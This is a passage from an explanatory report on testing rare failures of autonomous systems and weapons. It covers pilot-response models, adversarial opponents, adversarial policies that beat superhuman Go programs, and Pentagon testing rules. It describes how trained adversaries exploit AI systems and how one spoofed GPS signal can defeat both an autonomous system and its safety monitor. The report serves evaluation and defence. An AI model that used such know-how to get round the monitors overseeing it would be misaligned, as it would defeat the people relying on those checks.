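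About 100 of the cases in the last column occur because both pilots ignore the system, which happens in 1% of encounters if each does so independently 10% of the time. Conventional studies leave this case out and average only the results when both pilots respond and when one doesn't. For straight flight with TCAS, this gives about 5 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 111 in the full simulation.

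*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found a similar effect in a single encounter between two aircraft at the same height, simulated 10,000 times for each set of assumptions. No near mid-air collisions occurred when pilots always responded. When pilots followed each advisory only 80% of the time, the near mid-air collision rate was 0.58% with TCAS and 1.14% with ACAS Xa, although the average vertical distance between the aircraft was larger with ACAS Xa.

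The real response rate is uncertain. Stroeve cites a survey of 3,800 pilots, which implies that pilots don't follow about 11% of advisories, and European radar data that give 10% for first advisories. But US radar data on about 81,000 encounters near large airports suggest that pilots followed only 62% of instructions to climb or descend. If each pilot independently ignored the system 38% of the time, both would do so in 14% of encounters instead of 1%. That may overstate the danger, since the pilots surveyed most often said they didn't follow an advisory because they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it.

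Stroeve drew speeds, turns and climbs uniformly from set ranges, without trying to match real air traffic, so none of these figures is a risk per flight. The comparisons between pilot models are more informative than the absolute numbers.

### Deliberately pessimistic models

A tester can simulate deliberately worse disturbances instead of estimating the real ones. If the failure probability is acceptable even then, it should be acceptable in operation. Warner and colleagues chose this approach for the truck because real sensor noise is expensive to measure and varies between pieces of hardware.

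The approach assumes that less noise is never more dangerous. This is true of a system that fails only when an error exceeds a threshold. But suppose a system gives bad advice only when the error lies between 0.5 and 0.6. A better sensor that reduces the error's standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 would then raise the failure probability from 1.9% to 4.4%.

Something similar happened in the Dutch simulations. In encounters with turns and changes in vertical speed, ACAS Xa had 40 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters when only the altimeters had errors. When Stroeve added errors in the measured distance and direction of the other aircraft, the number fell to 34. The extra errors caused some near mid-air collisions but prevented more by changing the advice or its timing.

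A pessimistic model also has to be pessimistic in every way that matters, not only in the size of the errors. If a simulator draws an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 at each of 50 steps, the errors largely cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.14. A real sensor that is always off by 0.5 has smaller errors at most steps, but may be much more dangerous to software that averages its readings.

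### Betting on real trials

Real trials avoid the problem of a wrong disturbance model if they take place in representative conditions, but they are expensive. In April 2026, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, proposed using simulators to get more out of a small number of real trials, even when none of the simulators is accurate. Each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, and the aim is to estimate the average score. Before each trial, the algorithm does the following:

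1. It combines the predictions of many simulators into one predicted mean and variance, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far.
2. It bets that the next real score will be above the current estimate if the predicted mean is higher, and below it otherwise.
3. It sets the stake to the gap between the predicted mean and the current estimate, divided by the predicted variance, up to a maximum of 1. A cautious tester can use a fixed fraction of this.

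The new estimate is the average of all the real scores, weighted by their stakes. For example, if the current estimate is 0.30 and the simulators predict a mean of 0.34 with a variance of 0.10, the stake is 0.4, so the next real score has a weight of 0.4 in the average. Simulated scores influence the average only indirectly. Once the estimate agrees with the simulators' prediction, the stakes shrink and the estimate changes little.

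Unequal weights can introduce bias. Mahboob and colleagues show that their estimate has a smaller mean squared error than a plain average only if the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias. A tester can't check this directly, so they suggest having the algorithm place imaginary bets, starting with a wealth of 1, and tracking its wealth. If the simulators give it no advantage, its wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the predictions are useful, but it doesn't give the probability that the estimate beats a plain average.

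The first test of the method used a robot arm that moved a small bucket 102 millimetres. The reference value came from 119 real trials, and each estimate used 30 of them. The "simulators" were simple probability distributions that contained no model of the arm. Most sets of these simulators gave better estimates than the plain average in later rounds, but a deliberately skewed set did not. In a second test, ten versions of a simulated humanoid robot helped to estimate how well another simulated version followed speed commands.

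These tests measured average performance, and the method offers little help with rare failures. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, 30 real trials will almost certainly all be safe, and the estimated failure probability will then be zero however the trials are weighted.

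## Does the estimate survive an opponent who chooses the conditions?

An opponent can deliberately make a disturbance model wrong by bringing about conditions that were rare when engineers collected their data. We can treat the opponent's action a, such as a flight path, a decoy or the hour of an attack, separately from disturbances that nobody chooses, such as wind and sensor noise. The failure probability then becomes a function μ(a), the chance that the system fails when the opponent takes action a and the other disturbances follow the model.

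A single failure probability is an average of these values over an *opponent strategy*, the rule by which the opponent chooses its actions. If π(a) is the probability that the opponent chooses a, then

μ = Σ π(a) μ(a)

Testers can estimate μ(a) in a simulator, but they usually have to assume π(a).

### One tactic in 100,000 engagements

Suppose an air-defence weapon fails half the time against one unusual tactic and once in ten million engagements against any other. The testers assume, perhaps from records of past fighting, that opponents use the unusual tactic once in 100,000 engagements. The failure probability is then

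μ = 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁶

The estimate is correct for that opponent strategy, and about 98% of it comes from the one tactic. If an opponent discovers the tactic and uses it every time, the failure probability is 0.5, about 98,000 times the estimate, even though the weapon and the simulator have not changed.

| How often the opponent uses the tactic | Failure probability |
|---|---|
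| Never | 10⁻⁷ |
| Once in 100,000 engagements | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 1,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Once in 10 | 0.05 |
| Always | 0.5 |

The confidence interval doesn't account for this or any other error in the disturbance model. Bounds based on KL divergence don't help either, because this change of strategy produces a divergence of 11.5 nats, which is so large that they barely restrict the failure probability.

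An opponent can also exploit disturbances that nobody controls by waiting for favorable ones. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. Suppose this chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds half the time. One who holds out for a chance of at least 90% waits about ten days and succeeds 95% of the time. Testers who know exactly how often fog occurs may therefore still be unable to tell how often the weapon will have to fight in it.

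### Reusing the runs for another opponent

Testers can reweight stored runs for a different opponent strategy, as they can for any other change in the disturbance model. Suppose they simulate 1,000 engagements, using the unusual tactic in half of them, and draw all other disturbances from the disturbance model. About 250 runs fail, nearly all with the unusual tactic. Each failure with that tactic has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a reported error of about 5%.

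To estimate the failure probability against an opponent who always uses the tactic, the testers replace π(a) in the weights with the new strategy. Runs with the tactic now have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and all others have a weight of zero. With the same 250 failures, the estimated failure probability is 250 × 2/1,000 = 0.5.

The overall failure probability alone does not determine how often the weapon would fail against an opponent who chooses the tactic. A probability of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ could come from one disastrous tactic that opponents seldom use, or from a weapon that fails 5.1 times in a million against every tactic, in which case the opponent's choice makes no difference. Readers can tell the two apart only if the testers publish the failure probability μ(a) for each tactic a, or the runs themselves.

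The runs must also include the tactic often enough. If the testers had drawn 100,000 engagements from the assumed strategy, there would be a 37% chance that none used the tactic. If exactly one did, the reweighted estimate would be 1 if that run ended in failure and 0 otherwise. Testers who expect an adaptive opponent therefore have a reason to spread their runs over all the tactics, including those that contribute little to μ under the strategy they assume.

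Reweighting can't account for a tactic that the simulator leaves out, such as releasing decoys, or for any other missing disturbance. Mixing in ordinary runs doesn't help, because they draw on the same incomplete list of tactics.

### Forecasting the opponent

One response is to treat the opponent's choice as uncertain and estimate its probabilities as carefully as possible. The most developed version is adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out in 2009. The analyst works through the opponent's decision problem:

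1. List the opponent's options, goals and beliefs about what will work.
2. Because the analyst doesn't know the goals and beliefs, give each a probability distribution.
3. Draw one set of goals and beliefs, and find the action that would suit such an opponent best.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which action a comes out best is the estimate of π(a).

In the weapon example, an analyst might estimate a 2% chance that the opponent has discovered the tactic and will always use it. The failure probability is then 0.02 × 0.5 plus a negligible amount, or about 1%. This is roughly 2,000 times the original failure probability, and it depends almost entirely on the analyst's 2% estimate.

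The best argument for this approach is that governments and armies have to choose which risks to spend a limited budget on. An opponent with enough money and knowledge can defeat almost any system, so a list of worst cases may not help them much with that choice. An attack that any militia could carry out deserves more attention than one that requires a stolen copy of the software, and probabilities express that difference.

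Importance sampling also fits this approach. *Estimation of cyber network risk using rare event simulation* (Krall, Kuhl and Yang, 2020) applies it to intruders in a computer network. At each attempt, the simulated attacker picks a vulnerable machine within reach uniformly at random, then picks a service on that machine to attack. The chance of success comes from published severity scores. The importance weights correct for both whether each attempt succeeds and which targets the attacker chooses.

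The modeled attacker is skilled and never gives up early, but has a limited number of attempts and chooses machines without knowing which ones lead to the target. If an intruder has to pick the right machine out of ten, three times in a row, one who chooses at random will find the right route on the first try one time in a thousand, while one with a map of the network will find it every time. The assumption about how the attacker chooses machines can therefore matter as much as the severity scores.

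Another option is to estimate only the part that doesn't depend on the opponent's choice. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) calculates the chance that a cyberattack on a weapon system succeeds once an adversary has decided to try it, which is close to μ(a). Bryant leaves the probability of the attempt to intelligence experts. His attack trees break an attack into steps and combine their probabilities. If an intruder has a 1% chance of controlling a device on a fictional drone and then a 45% chance of sending a false navigation message from it, the chance of doing both is 0.45%.

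However, such numbers can rest on an unnoticed assumption about the opponent's strategy. Bryant estimates the chance that one of the drone's operators is a spy from 83 confirmed insider cases in the US defence workforce between 1985 and 2017. Even if nine out of ten spies escape detection, this gives about 1 in 100,000 per person, or 0.2% for 200 operators. But that rate reflects how hard past adversaries tried to recruit insiders across the whole workforce. An adversary who concentrated on these 200 people might be much more likely to recruit one.

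Bryant gives one route a probability of zero because the drone's design rules it out. He keeps the route in the tree so that testers still consider it, but accepts that a small probability might be better than zero in case an adversary finds a way around the design.

### The case against forecasts

In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed the government's assessment of bioterrorism risk and objected to treating terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities. It called for models in which terrorists observe the country's defences and pursue their own goals. Barry Ezell and colleagues replied in 2010 that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an earthquake, depends on what the analyst knows. They said intelligence agencies, which follow terrorists' motives and abilities, are arguably among the best sources for probabilities of terrorist attacks.

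Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 paper to rebut this reply. They argue that attackers act on their own information, so even well-calibrated experts can give probabilities that lead to bad decisions if the attackers know something the experts don't. In their main example, the attacker wants only to succeed. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 at either.

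On these numbers the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack will work. If an attack on B would fail, as it would 40% of the time, the attacker tries A instead. The next table shows the expected number of deaths, calculated with the attack probabilities from Brown and Cox.

| What the attacker can find out | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Deaths if B has heavy protection | Deaths if both have light protection |
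|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A when an attack on either target would succeed, and doesn't attack when neither would. All three rows are consistent with the 30% and 60% that both sides started with, so those figures don't determine how likely each attack is. Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across them is smallest. Here that means protecting both targets.

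Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, because it is the only row where the attacker sometimes decides not to attack. That row does have the fewest attacks, but not the fewest successful ones. An attacker who can learn nothing succeeds 60% of the time, while one who can check both plans attacks 72% of the time and succeeds whenever he attacks.

A forecast can also change what it is forecasting. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks, avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks the experts rated most likely then have a probability of zero. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might copy whichever attack the experts considered most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict the attack just as well.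 A published list of a weapon's failure probabilities by tactic could have either effect.

Ezell answered that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations his own team had already described. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not refuted any of their examples. They added that the attacker may be able to distinguish situations that look identical to the defender, in which case the defender's information may not determine a probability for the attacker's action.

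### The worst case and the value of a game

A tester can avoid forecasting the opponent by reporting the largest value of μ(a), which is the worst case. The failure probability under any opponent strategy is an average of the μ(a) values, so it can't exceed this maximum, provided that the list of actions is complete. In the weapon example, this maximum is 0.5.

The tester should assume the worst case only for the opponent's action. Wind and sensor noise should still follow the disturbance model, because a search that also controls them, as in adaptive stress testing, can almost always force a failure. The largest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too high. If each of 1,000 tactics causes failure 10% of the time and the tester runs each one ten times, one or two will probably cause failure in at least half of their runs by chance. Estimating the failure probability of the apparent worst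 tactic from new runs corrects this.

The calculation changes if the weapon's operator can also choose. Suppose the weapon has two versions of its software. Version 1 fails 50% of the time against tactic A and never against tactic B, and version 2 does the reverse. An opponent who knows which version it faces can make the weapon fail 50% of the time. But if the operator picks the version by tossing a coin before each mission, and the opponent can't learn the result, the weapon fails 25% of the time against either tactic. An opponent who also picks its tactic by tossing a coin makes the weapon fail 25% of the time whatever the operator does. This 25% is the *value of the game*, the result that each side can guarantee. The pair of coin tosses is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

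*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. For an operator who always uses version 1, it is 25 percentage points, the difference between a 50% failure probability and the value of the game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the average amount each player could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The paper warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle programs that beat those opponents but lose to one that adapts.

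Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games. In large ones, they freeze the system, train an adversary against it and measure how well the adversary does. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might do more harm.

### What the disagreement is about

The three positions are closer than the debate suggests. Adversarial risk analysis makes the opponent's action depend on what the opponent wants and knows. Brown and Cox say this dependence can be modelled, and object to leaving it out. All sides can accept every number in the table of expected deaths.

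They differ over whether the defender can give a useful probability to what the attacker can find out. Suppose r is the probability that the attacker can check whether B will work, and that otherwise the attacker can learn nothing. Protecting only B leads to 60,000 + 120,000r expected deaths, and protecting both leads to 120,000 + 24,000r. These are equal when r is 0.625, so an analyst who forecasts opponents would estimate r and protect only B if r is below that value. Brown and Cox would protect both unless there is good evidence about r.

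Forecasting works best when r is clearly on one side of the threshold, because a rough estimate is then good enough. In this example, the cautious choice causes at most 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing, while protecting only B causes as many as 198,000 if the attacker can check both plans. In other problems, the cautious choice may do so much harm that a weak forecast is better than none. For a weapon, the corresponding question is how likely an opponent is to find the bad tactic, and some of the best evidence on that comes from a board game.

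### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training it could query KataGo's network about any position.

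The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as deeply, which can take more than an hour per move. It usually won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

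Human amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Games against strong players show how KataGo performs against good play, but they almost never include the adversary's strategy. In terms of the weapon example, those games sampled an opponent strategy that gave the bad tactic a probability close to zero.

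If each player is equally likely to move first, two perfect players would each win half the time. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

Human players can also exploit the weakness. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. By contrast, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He played in an ordinary, cautious way, and most experts had expected him to lose. The two results involve different versions of KataGo, but they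 give an idea of how much more an opponent can gain from a hidden weakness than from skill.

### How the defences fared

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. The original adversary eventually lost all 50 games against one new version, even though that version searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games, again by capturing rings.

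Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo learned to resist. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network most language models use. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
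|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row is a different adversary. The adversary in the first row found a new attack that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The others all used variants of the ring attack that look much the same to a human.

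The defences did have some effect. The adversary that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo to resist any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding the attack. The defended program usually beat every adversary it had already played, but it usually lost to the next new one.

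Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. This shows better resistance to a known attack, which the earlier defences also achieved, but it is weak evidence of how the new network would perform against an opponent who can adapt to it.

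Work on other games supports the same conclusion. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an adversary trained to exploit them, though with only one training run for each. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied set of opponents made programs harder to exploit than training alone, but a new adversary eventually beat each of them more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found some progress in the bluffing game Liar's Poker, where trained adversaries gained less from later versions of a program than from earlier ones but still made a profit of about 0.25 units per round.

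An experiment on simulated robots suggests that this problem also arises outside games. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks on a self-driving car and a walking humanoid robot while another agent wrote defences, over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds with the humanoid, the attackers began to target the new defence. A defence can therefore give the opponent new ways to attack. The experiment had only one series of rounds for each robot, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

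### What limits a real opponent

The adversaries in Go had an exact copy of the program and could play against it as often as they liked. Few opponents facing a weapon have either advantage, so the Go results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

The opponent's *information* about the system made a large difference in Go. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo 97% of the time won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. But the human expert also beat Leela Zero, using only an understanding of the strategy. An opponent may therefore need a copy of the system to discover a weakness, but much less information to exploit it.

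The attacks took a moderate amount of computing. Training the adversary took about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred, which was 14% of the computing used for KataGo. After the nine rounds of defence, the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. In the weapon example, suppose the opponent has 100,000 possible tactics and a simulator that takes one second per run. Trying each tactic once takes about 28 hours and has an even chance of exposing the bad one.

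Tseng and colleagues propose the amount of computing needed to train a successful adversary as one measure of robustness. Testers of other systems could report something similar, such as the worst μ(a) they found with a given amount of computing. But this would show only that an opponent with the same computing and method could do as well, and one with a better method might need less computing.

*Time* can favour either side. KataGo's weakness remained undiscovered for about three years, and a defender who learns of an attack can often train against it quickly. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A defender may therefore keep up if it can update its systems between engagements, but may not if its weapons carry the same software throughout a war.

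*The number of attempts* matters most when the opponent has to learn in combat. Suppose an opponent without a simulator uses the bad tactic once in 100,000 engagements, as the testers assumed, but recognises it as soon as it works and uses it every time from then on. In a war with 1,000 engagements, the chance of this discovery is only 0.5%. If it happens, about 250 more failures follow, because the discovery comes halfway through the war on average and the weapon then fails half the time. The expected number of failures is therefore about 1.25 per war. This is about 250 times the 0.005 implied by the original estimate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per engagement, even though the opponent began with the strategy that the testers assumed.

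### Why identical systems fail together

In that example, 99.5% of wars have almost no failures and the rest have hundreds. Engineers often treat failures of separate machines as independent, which makes many failures at once seem extremely unlikely. An opponent who repeats a successful tactic removes that independence, because every copy of the software has the same weakness.

Suppose an opponent uses the same tactic against 20 identical weapons in one engagement. If the weapons failed independently, each with probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least ten would fail would be about 10⁻⁴⁸. Under the assumed opponent strategy, the chance is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, because all 20 face the bad tactic together once in 100,000 engagements. If the opponent knows the tactic, the chance is 59%. The average failure probability is the same in the first two cases, so a commander can't use it to judge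 how likely the weapons are to fail together.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) treats deliberate interference by an enemy as one of the main concerns about autonomous weapons. Scharre points out that everyone who runs a nuclear power plant wants it to work safely, whereas a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. An enemy who can predict how the software behaves can exploit it without breaking into it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. If one weapon has a flaw that makes it attack the wrong targets, others of the same type may do so at the same time.

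Scharre finds a civilian parallel in the stock market crash of May 2010, when the main US share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was significantly responsible for the order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Researchers still dispute the causes, and several probably acted together. Stock exchanges have since begun halting trading automatically when prices fall too fast. No outside authority can stop the fighting in a war, so Scharre argues that armies need their own safeguards, including people who can halt a weapon when it starts to fail.

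Such a halt can greatly reduce the damage from a shared weakness. If the operators in the 1,000-engagement war withdrew the weapon after its third failure, the expected number of failures would fall from 1.25 to about 0.015. They would also lose the use of the weapon, which may be what the opponent wanted.

Using several different systems is another protection, like the two software versions in the earlier game. If half the weapons run each version, no single tactic affects more than half of them, provided the versions have different weaknesses. But the ring attack worked to some degree against at least six Go programs from different developers, including commercial ones, and against the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built and trained from scratch. They suspect the common cause is learning through self-play. Weapons from different manufacturers could also share a weakness if they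 learned from similar data or against similar simulated opponents.

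## What can testers of autonomous weapons claim from these methods?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive applies to weapons that select and engage targets without further operator action, and to semi-autonomous weapons that engage targets an operator has selected.

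The directive's definition of failure includes software errors, human mistakes, and enemy actions such as jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor). A failure probability that leaves out enemy actions therefore covers only part of that definition.

The directive sets no numerical limit but calls for reducing the probability and consequences of *unintended engagements* to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. A weapon that never fired would have none, so testers need separate probabilities for hitting the wrong target and for missing the right one. Suppose a stricter rule for opening fire cuts unintended engagements from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per mission but raises the share of attackers that get through from 1% to 5%. A tester who reported only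 the first change would hide the loss of protection.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by aircraft, missiles and other equipment are exempt from this review but must still be tested.

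These rules may be changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tighter definitions.

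### Simulation and live tests

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams to alternate between simulation and live testing. Simulations are fast and can cover trillions of scenarios, but they rely on simplifying assumptions. Live tests are more accurate but slow and expensive. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. When the two disagree, it advises testers to look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and repeat the earlier runs.

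By the rule of three, a trillion plain runs without a failure would put the failure probability below 3 × 10⁻¹² under the simulator's disturbance model. Live tests cannot check such a figure, since 30 safe flights only put the failure probability below about 10%, but they can check whether the simulator correctly predicts ordinary quantities such as navigation error. The guidebook advises comparing the spread of these quantities as well as their average, and the sensor example showed that the spread can greatly affect the probability of rare failures.

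The guidebook advises testers to save accurate, expensive tests for cases between those in which they know the AI will fail and those in which they know it will easily succeed, because they learn little from either extreme. This is a good way to learn about a weapon, but an estimate of the failure probability still has to include the cases left out. Suppose a weapon always fails in 1% of operating conditions, fails 2% of the time in another 9%, and never fails in the rest. If testers try only the middle group, they will see a failure rate of about 2%. The overall failure probability is 1.18%, and about 85% of it comes from conditions they skipped.

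Another recommended method, automatic domain randomisation, has a computer vary the weather, terrain, sensor noise and other conditions within ranges that the testers set. The guidebook warns that setting realistic ranges takes expertise. A drone that fails in winds above 18 metres per second will fail in 10% of runs if the computer draws wind speeds evenly between 0 and 20, and in 55% if it draws them evenly between 0 and 40. Neither figure is a failure probability unless real winds follow the same distribution.

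The Department of Defense's guidebook also calls for *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler program monitors the autonomous software and takes over if it is about to do something unsafe. Under the guidebook, testers who have validated such a monitor can present weaker evidence about the software itself. If the software makes a dangerous choice in one mission in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such choice in 100, the probability of an uncaught dangerous choice is 10⁻⁵ per mission, provided the two fail independently. But if both rely on the same GPS signal, an opponent may be able to mislead both with one false signal, and the probability could be as high as 10⁻³.

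### Searching for boundaries

The guidebook lists the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built to make field tests cheaper by picking out a few informative scenarios. The tool looks for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019, *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*).

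In one example, an underwater vehicle has to reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. Moving one obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale makes the difference between a collision and a safe run in which the vehicle abandons the waypoint and heads for the recovery point.

The search works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses which features of the scenario to vary and how to score each run.
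2. The tool simulates some scenarios and fits a *surrogate model*, a quick approximation that predicts the scores of scenarios it hasn't simulated.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted scores vary most and where it has few earlier samples. It simulates these, refits the surrogate and repeats.
4. It groups the results by outcome and returns pairs of neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes.

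Such a pair helps with diagnosis because the two scenarios differ so little. The tool can also score goals such as completing the mission and staying safe separately, so it finds failures other than collisions.

Early versions assumed that a scenario always produced the same result. To test the effect of noise, Mullins and colleagues simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random ocean currents and drift in the navigation system. The vehicle could detect obstacles by sonar but had to rely on its estimated position to avoid no-go areas, and its software planned routes without allowing for errors in that estimate. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle once completed the mission safely, once stayed safe but failed the mission, and once completed the mission but broke a safety rule.

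Noise turns a sharp boundary into a band where the outcome is uncertain. On artificial test problems, the adaptive search still located the boundaries better than evenly spread samples did, but this advantage disappeared once the noise made the outcome uncertain almost everywhere.

### Why a boundary gives no failure probability

In the normal-distribution example, a boundary search would soon find that the system fails when the sensor error exceeds 4. Raising the standard deviation of that error from 1 to 1.1 makes failure more than four times as likely but does not move the boundary. The search also samples both sides of the boundary, so perhaps half of its runs fail with either standard deviation.

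A boundary search can also miss failures that noise causes only occasionally. A pass-or-fail result with failure probability μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 when a scenario fails half the time and 0.001 when it fails once in 1,000 runs. A search for high variance is therefore unlikely to sample the second kind of scenario, and ten runs there would show no failure 99% of the time. If each of the 40,000 underwater scenarios had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, all 400,000 runs together would produce 0.4 failures on average.

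Boundaries are still useful for estimation because they show where to centre the proposal distribution. With the boundary at 4, a disturbance model and 450 fresh weighted runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. But if the search misses a boundary, the estimate will leave out the corresponding failure mode.

### Searches for GPS attacks and emergent behaviour

In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos searched for failures in a simulated convoy relevant to the US Army. A lead vehicle drove along a set path, and a second vehicle used the Robotics Technology Kernel, an autonomous driving software package, to follow the first. Simulated attacks blocked GPS data, shifted the reported position by a fixed distance or made it drift steadily.

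A genetic algorithm chose when each attack began, how long it lasted and how strong it was. Such algorithms keep the best attempts from each round, then combine and alter them to produce the next. This one favoured severe failures, varied test cases and an even spread of outcomes. It measured severity by comparison with a run without an attack, so it could distinguish an easy success from a mission the vehicle barely completed.

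The search found many more conditions that cause failure than random attacks did. In the last round, a shift as small as 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second (6 metres per minute) was enough to cause failure. Engineers can use this result to see how little an attacker may need to do, but not to estimate how often the convoy would fail in operation. The proportion of failures among the tests depends on what the algorithm was designed to do, which included spreading outcomes evenly.

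*Emergent behaviour* arises from the interaction of a system's parts without anyone having designed it. *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024) describes using Bayesian machine learning to search defence simulations for such behaviour, which appears there as rare, extreme events. Methods of this kind typically fit a statistical model to the runs so far, then simulate cases where its prediction is extreme or very uncertain. An event that is rare in the simulations may be common in war, because its simulated frequency depends on which cases the analysts included.

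Nobody appears to have published an importance sampling estimate of how often an autonomous weapon fails against an opponent, although armed forces may have classified ones. The closest published example is probably Krall and colleagues' estimate for a computer network, in which a simulated intruder chooses targets at random.

### Five claims a tester might make

The claims in this table run from the best supported to the least.

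| Claim | Support | Main assumptions | After a software update | After a new enemy tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon can fail in this way | Strong | The simulator is right about this run | Rerun the failing case | Still true |
| Failure rate for hazards that nobody chooses | Good if testers have measured the hazards | Correct disturbance model, no important failure mode missed | Estimate again | Void if the opponent can cause the hazard or wait for it |
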